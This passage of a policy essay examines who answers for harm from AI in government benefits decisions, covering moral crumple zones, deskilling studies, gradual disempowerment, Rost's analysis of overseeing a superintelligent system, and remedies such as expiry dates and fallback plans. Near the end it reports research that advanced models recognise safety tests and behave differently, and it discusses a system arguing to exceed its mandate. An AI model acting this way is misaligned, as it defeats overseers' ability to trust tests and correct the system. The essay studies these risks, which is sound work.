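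Regulators have penalised few people under the regime, and a manager can protect herself by collecting paperwork to show she took reasonable steps. Parliament first passed a tougher rule that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, then repealed it before it took effect. The regime also doesn't cover ministers, who may have chosen the policy that made the software necessary. Even in finance, it leaves some questions about AI open. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain who in a firm should answer for harm that AI causes.

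### The person nearest the machine

Naming a person can also make matters worse if she becomes the "moral crumple zone" described earlier, taking the blame for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the human operator of an automated system protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

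One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. Operators made serious mistakes and took much of the blame, but they were acting on what the panel showed. The official who reads a summary without the word "fatigue" is in a similar position.

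If personal duties fall on whoever signed, more people will be blamed for failures they could not control. An agency could also do this to someone more senior, by naming a manager who has no budget for testing and no right to question the supplier. A fairer scheme would give each person duties only over what she controls.

| Person | Power she would need | Duty that could go with it |
|---|---|---|
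| Official who decides the claim | See all the evidence, ask for more, and depart from the software without penalty | Weigh the evidence and give her own reasons |
| Manager of the queue | Set workloads and targets | Allow enough time, and pass on reports of repeated errors |
| Senior official for the system | Change or suspend the software | Test it, monitor it and reopen affected claims |
| Executive at the supplier | Control versions and records | Disclose changes, keep the evidence and answer a tribunal's questions |
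| Minister | Set the policy and budget | Defend to parliament the errors that the policy accepts |

If someone lacks a power in the middle column, responsibility should pass to whoever withheld it. If an official reports that three minutes is too short, her manager, rather than she, would be responsible for anything she missed that a longer look would have shown. Everyone would then have a reason to pass blame upwards, so the scheme needs a point where blame stops. The law could hold the senior official responsible unless she can show that she gave the people below her the means to do the work.

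The decision record would help settle such disputes. If it shows that the official who signed had 140 files that day and nobody had time to open the consultant's report, questions should go to the manager and the senior official. They should go to the official who signed if the record shows only 12 files and a free afternoon, but the report was still left unopened.

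## Can human authority last as AI does more of the work?

Matching officials' duties to their powers helps applicants only while officials can still carry out those duties. An official who has decided disability claims for twenty years notices when a form records how far someone can walk but not what happens afterwards. Her successor, who may only ever have reviewed software recommendations, has the same title and legal power to disagree but may not know what to look for.

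### How authority could wear away

People could lose authority over a system without anyone deciding to give it up. The argument for this has five steps, some with stronger evidence than others.

| Step | In the benefits agency | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves to AI | Software reads the files and recommends decisions | Observed in many governments |
| Staff lose practice | Officials stop reading whole files, and recruits never learn to | Mixed, and mostly from medicine |
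| Overriding becomes costly | Disagreeing takes extra time and a written justification | Observed in some workplaces; nobody has shown that the cost grows over time |
| The institution depends on the system | Too few officials remain to decide claims without it | Observed with older software |
| Formal authority remains without the ability to use it | The minister may switch the system off but cannot afford to | A prediction, at the scale of whole institutions |

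An agency can quickly come to depend on AI software because much of the saving comes from employing fewer people. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and employs ten officials, enough to spend ten minutes reviewing each of the software's decisions. If deciding a claim without the software takes an hour, those officials could handle only one claim in six. After four weeks without the software, about 6,400 of the 7,700 new claims would be undecided. A senior official with clear power to suspend a faulty system might leave it running to avoid that backlog.

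Britain's Post Office shows how long an institution can remain dependent on software, even when that software isn't AI. In December 2019 the High Court held that the Post Office's branch accounting system, Horizon, had contained faults that could make money appear to be missing. By then, courts had convicted hundreds of people who ran branches, often on evidence from Horizon. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run the system in 2025 because it had not managed to replace it.

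### Why nobody may stop it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it depends on their taxes, work and cooperation, and because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, elections could continue while the state lost many of its other reasons to serve its citizens.

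Their main comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. They also warn that a remedy in one part of society can move the problem to another. If people lost their jobs to automation and the government supported them from taxes on AI profits, they would depend on the state they used to fund, and would have less leverage over the agency that pays their benefits.

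This argument is largely a forecast, and its comparison with oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Pensioners also pose a difficulty. Most do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Their votes may protect them only because other citizens still supply the work and taxes, but the example suggests that formal rights can protect people more than Kulveit and colleagues allow.

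In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another in institutions such as courts and universities. An institution keeps its knowledge alive when new employees learn from their predecessors and adapt what they learn to new circumstances. It changes its rules when people stop, reflect and disagree. Two officials who argue about what "reliably" means may persuade their agency to write better guidance. If software applies the old pattern instead, nobody has a reason to raise the question.

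Expertise can disappear in this way even if nobody forgets anything. If 12 per cent of officials leave each year, about half of those who decided claims before the software arrived will remain after five years, and just over a quarter after ten. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers and workers may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. An agency could therefore cut its training programmes years before the software is good enough to replace trained staff.

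Hartzog and Silbey go too far when they claim that AI will damage institutions even when people use it well. They argue that staff lose skill when the system is right and that someone has to repair the damage when it is wrong. Because their argument counts both accuracy and error as harm, it is hard to refute, and it cannot show how large the harm is. Part of their evidence on skill is a survey in which workers reported less mental effort when using generative AI. But people can put in less effort without losing ability, and researchers can measure lost ability only by testing people without the AI.

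### What happens when doctors lose the software

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four clinics in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible bowel growths on the doctor's screen during an examination. After the clinics introduced the software, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. This happened to let the researchers compare unaided examinations from before and after the introduction.

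The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the clinics were busier in the second, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths anyway. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that studies like this one cannot establish how large or lasting such effects are.

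A later Norwegian trial tested much the same question and found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
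|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. These doctors lost that gain afterward but did not fall below their starting level.

The trial is not an exact replication, because it counted different growths and ran much longer. It also does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range extends from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. AI had not helped them find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in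 the last phase.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility in medicine, but not the inevitable result that Hartzog and Silbey expect.

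Aviation gives a better idea of which skills are at risk. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An official's ability to notice what a form leaves out is closer to these mental skills than to handling the controls. Nobody appears to have measured whether benefits officials lose this ability.

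### When people cannot follow the system

The danger discussed so far is that people become worse at checking software. Rost considers what happens if people stay as they are but the system becomes far more capable than any of them. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who hold power and those who live under it think similarly enough to assess each other's reasons.

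Rost tests the assumption on a hypothetical superintelligent system with limited public powers, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. To make the case as favourable as he can, he assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, that people may override it, and that its authority lapses unless they renew it. He then asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions.

| Dimension | What it requires | Result for the superintelligent system |
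|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | A body can demand an explanation and impose consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails; needs new political theory |
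| Subsidiarity | It holds only powers that lower levels of government cannot use effectively | Fails; better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Fails; better design might repair it |

Legitimacy fails because the system's reasoning may be beyond human understanding. Rost distinguishes this from opacity, where people could follow the reasoning if they had access to it. Better tools or disclosure can fix opacity, but they can't help with reasoning that nobody could follow. Non-domination fails because the usual remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their powers, don't remove an advantage that comes from greater ability.

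Subsidiarity would be harder to maintain if the system did its job well. Legislators would have good reasons to give it more work, a crisis might lead it to exceed its mandate, and the boundaries between problems are often unclear. Rost thinks independent reviewers could enforce legal limits on its mandate. He also suggests using several systems that check one another, since relying on one would create a single point of failure. These safeguards are less certain than they appear in the table. Somebody would still have to enforce the limits against a system that could argue for exceeding them better than anyone could argue against it, and Rost accepts that this brings back the problem of how to correct the system.

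The safeguards on a superintelligent system would all weaken at once, because each would depend on the same human ability to judge what the system was doing. With a central bank, if one safeguard is weak, the others still work. Legislators may not follow all of the bank's reasoning, but they can still see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a different one.

### From superintelligence to a benefits office

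Very little of this applies to today's benefits software. A tribunal doesn't need to match the software's abilities to find out that the woman has to lie down after walking 200 metres. If it can't learn how the software scored her, the reason is more likely to be a trade secret or a missing log than the limits of human understanding.

Rost reaches a similar conclusion about most current arrangements in a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which applies the six conditions to six cases, including American sentencing tools, the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of the failures come from things governments can change, such as secrecy, staffing and weak enforcement. The FDA does best on accountability and correction. It can recall a medical device and agree in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device without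 a new review.

Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than correction and resilience, which seemed to improve when institutions had better rules and powers. This fits the theory, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how it works. But one person made all the ratings. The most capable systems in the sample also had the newest and weakest regulation, so Rost cannot tell whether capability or weak regulation caused the strain, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

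Two parts of the argument carry over better than the rest. First, safeguards can fail together without any superintelligence. If the official, the colleague who reconsiders her decision and the auditor all read the same software-written summary, all three will miss any fact it leaves out. Second, overseers can stop being comparable in ability to the software because they lose expertise. Even software of modest ability can be beyond them if the people who knew how to check it have retired.

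Testing may be an early exception to the reassuring picture. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with up to about 80 per cent accuracy, and reports that they behave differently when they do. An agency that builds its software on such a model could not assume that good test results predict how the software will treat real claims.

### Keeping people in practice

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. Remedies for lost skill have this weakness because they cost money every year to preserve an ability the agency may seldom need, so a manager looking for savings is likely to cut them early.

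The most direct remedy is for officials to work regularly without the system. If the agency had them decide 5 per cent of its 100,000 claims unaided, at an hour each instead of ten minutes, it would need about 4,200 extra hours a year, or two and a half full-time officials on top of its ten. If officials make more mistakes than the software, some applicants would also get worse decisions. The agency could reduce that harm by running the software afterwards and sending disagreements to a second official, which would also show whether the staff's judgement was declining.

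Doing some work without AI may not be enough to preserve people's skills. Doctors at the Polish clinics still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, but detection fell. If AI caused the fall, people may need training and feedback as well as practice. Airline pilots get training and feedback in simulators. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often when conditions allow. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no sufficient way to check whether pilots were keeping their manual skills. A benefits agency should therefore measure how well its staff work without AI, as well as how many hours they spend doing so.

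Staff rotation spreads the practice more widely. Officials could move between reviewing the software's recommendations, deciding claims unaided and preparing appeals, where they would see which facts the first decision missed. Rotation costs less than extra staff, but people take time to settle into each job and may never become expert in any of them. The American licensing rule for nuclear reactor operators is a partial precedent. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming licensed duties. No benefits agency appears to have tested a similar rule for staff who work with AI.

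### Permissions that run out

Delegated authority can also expire unless somebody renews it. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, who received wide powers in an emergency for no more than six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The limit worked while other Romans could enforce it, but Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

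An expiry date requires a system's supporters to make the case for continuing it, rather than leaving critics to persuade the government to stop it. Preparing for each renewal takes work, and staff and suppliers face some uncertainty. If renewal becomes routine, these burdens bring no benefit. American presidents, for example, have renewed the national emergency over Iran, first declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades.

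France put an expiry date on one public use of AI. A 2023 law allowed software to scan video of crowds for unusual events around the Paris Olympics, but only until March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software's performance varied widely, and the government tried to extend the trial anyway. The Constitutional Council struck down the first extension because Parliament had attached it to an unrelated bill. The deadline forced the government to ask again in public, though it did not settle whether the software should continue.

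An expiry date gives a minister little control over an AI system if the agency cannot work without the system. If letting it expire would leave 6,400 claims undecided within a month, she will sign almost any renewal. She has a real choice only if the agency has another way to decide claims.

### Working without the system, or with another one

A fallback plan sets out how an agency will keep working if its software fails or has to be suspended. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service, which shut down its systems across the country. Hospital staff went back to paper and kept treating patients, but many people lost appointments and the service needed about four months to restore its systems. Staff could keep working because they still knew how to do the work without the computers. Officials who had never decided a claim unaided would not have that knowledge.

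To find out whether its plan works, an agency would have to switch the software off for a day or two, accept a short backlog and keep enough trained people on call. In a longer failure, it could limit the harm by making provisional payments to people whose claims looked strong, though some of that money would go to people who didn't qualify. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave a supplier of important digital services. These duties can cover AI that a bank buys from outside, but they don't apply to benefits agencies.

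A second supplier lets an agency replace one company's software without stopping work. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, under contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. After Boeing's spacecraft developed faults in 2024, NASA brought it back empty and returned the two astronauts on a SpaceX craft. In AI, the Pentagon has agreements with several companies. To have the same option, a benefits agency would have to pay for two systems, keep its records in a form that both could use, and send each enough work to know that it was ready.

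The agency would also have to check that the two products did not run on the same underlying model. Having two independent suppliers would let it replace either one's software, but it would still depend on software if none of its officials could decide a claim without it.
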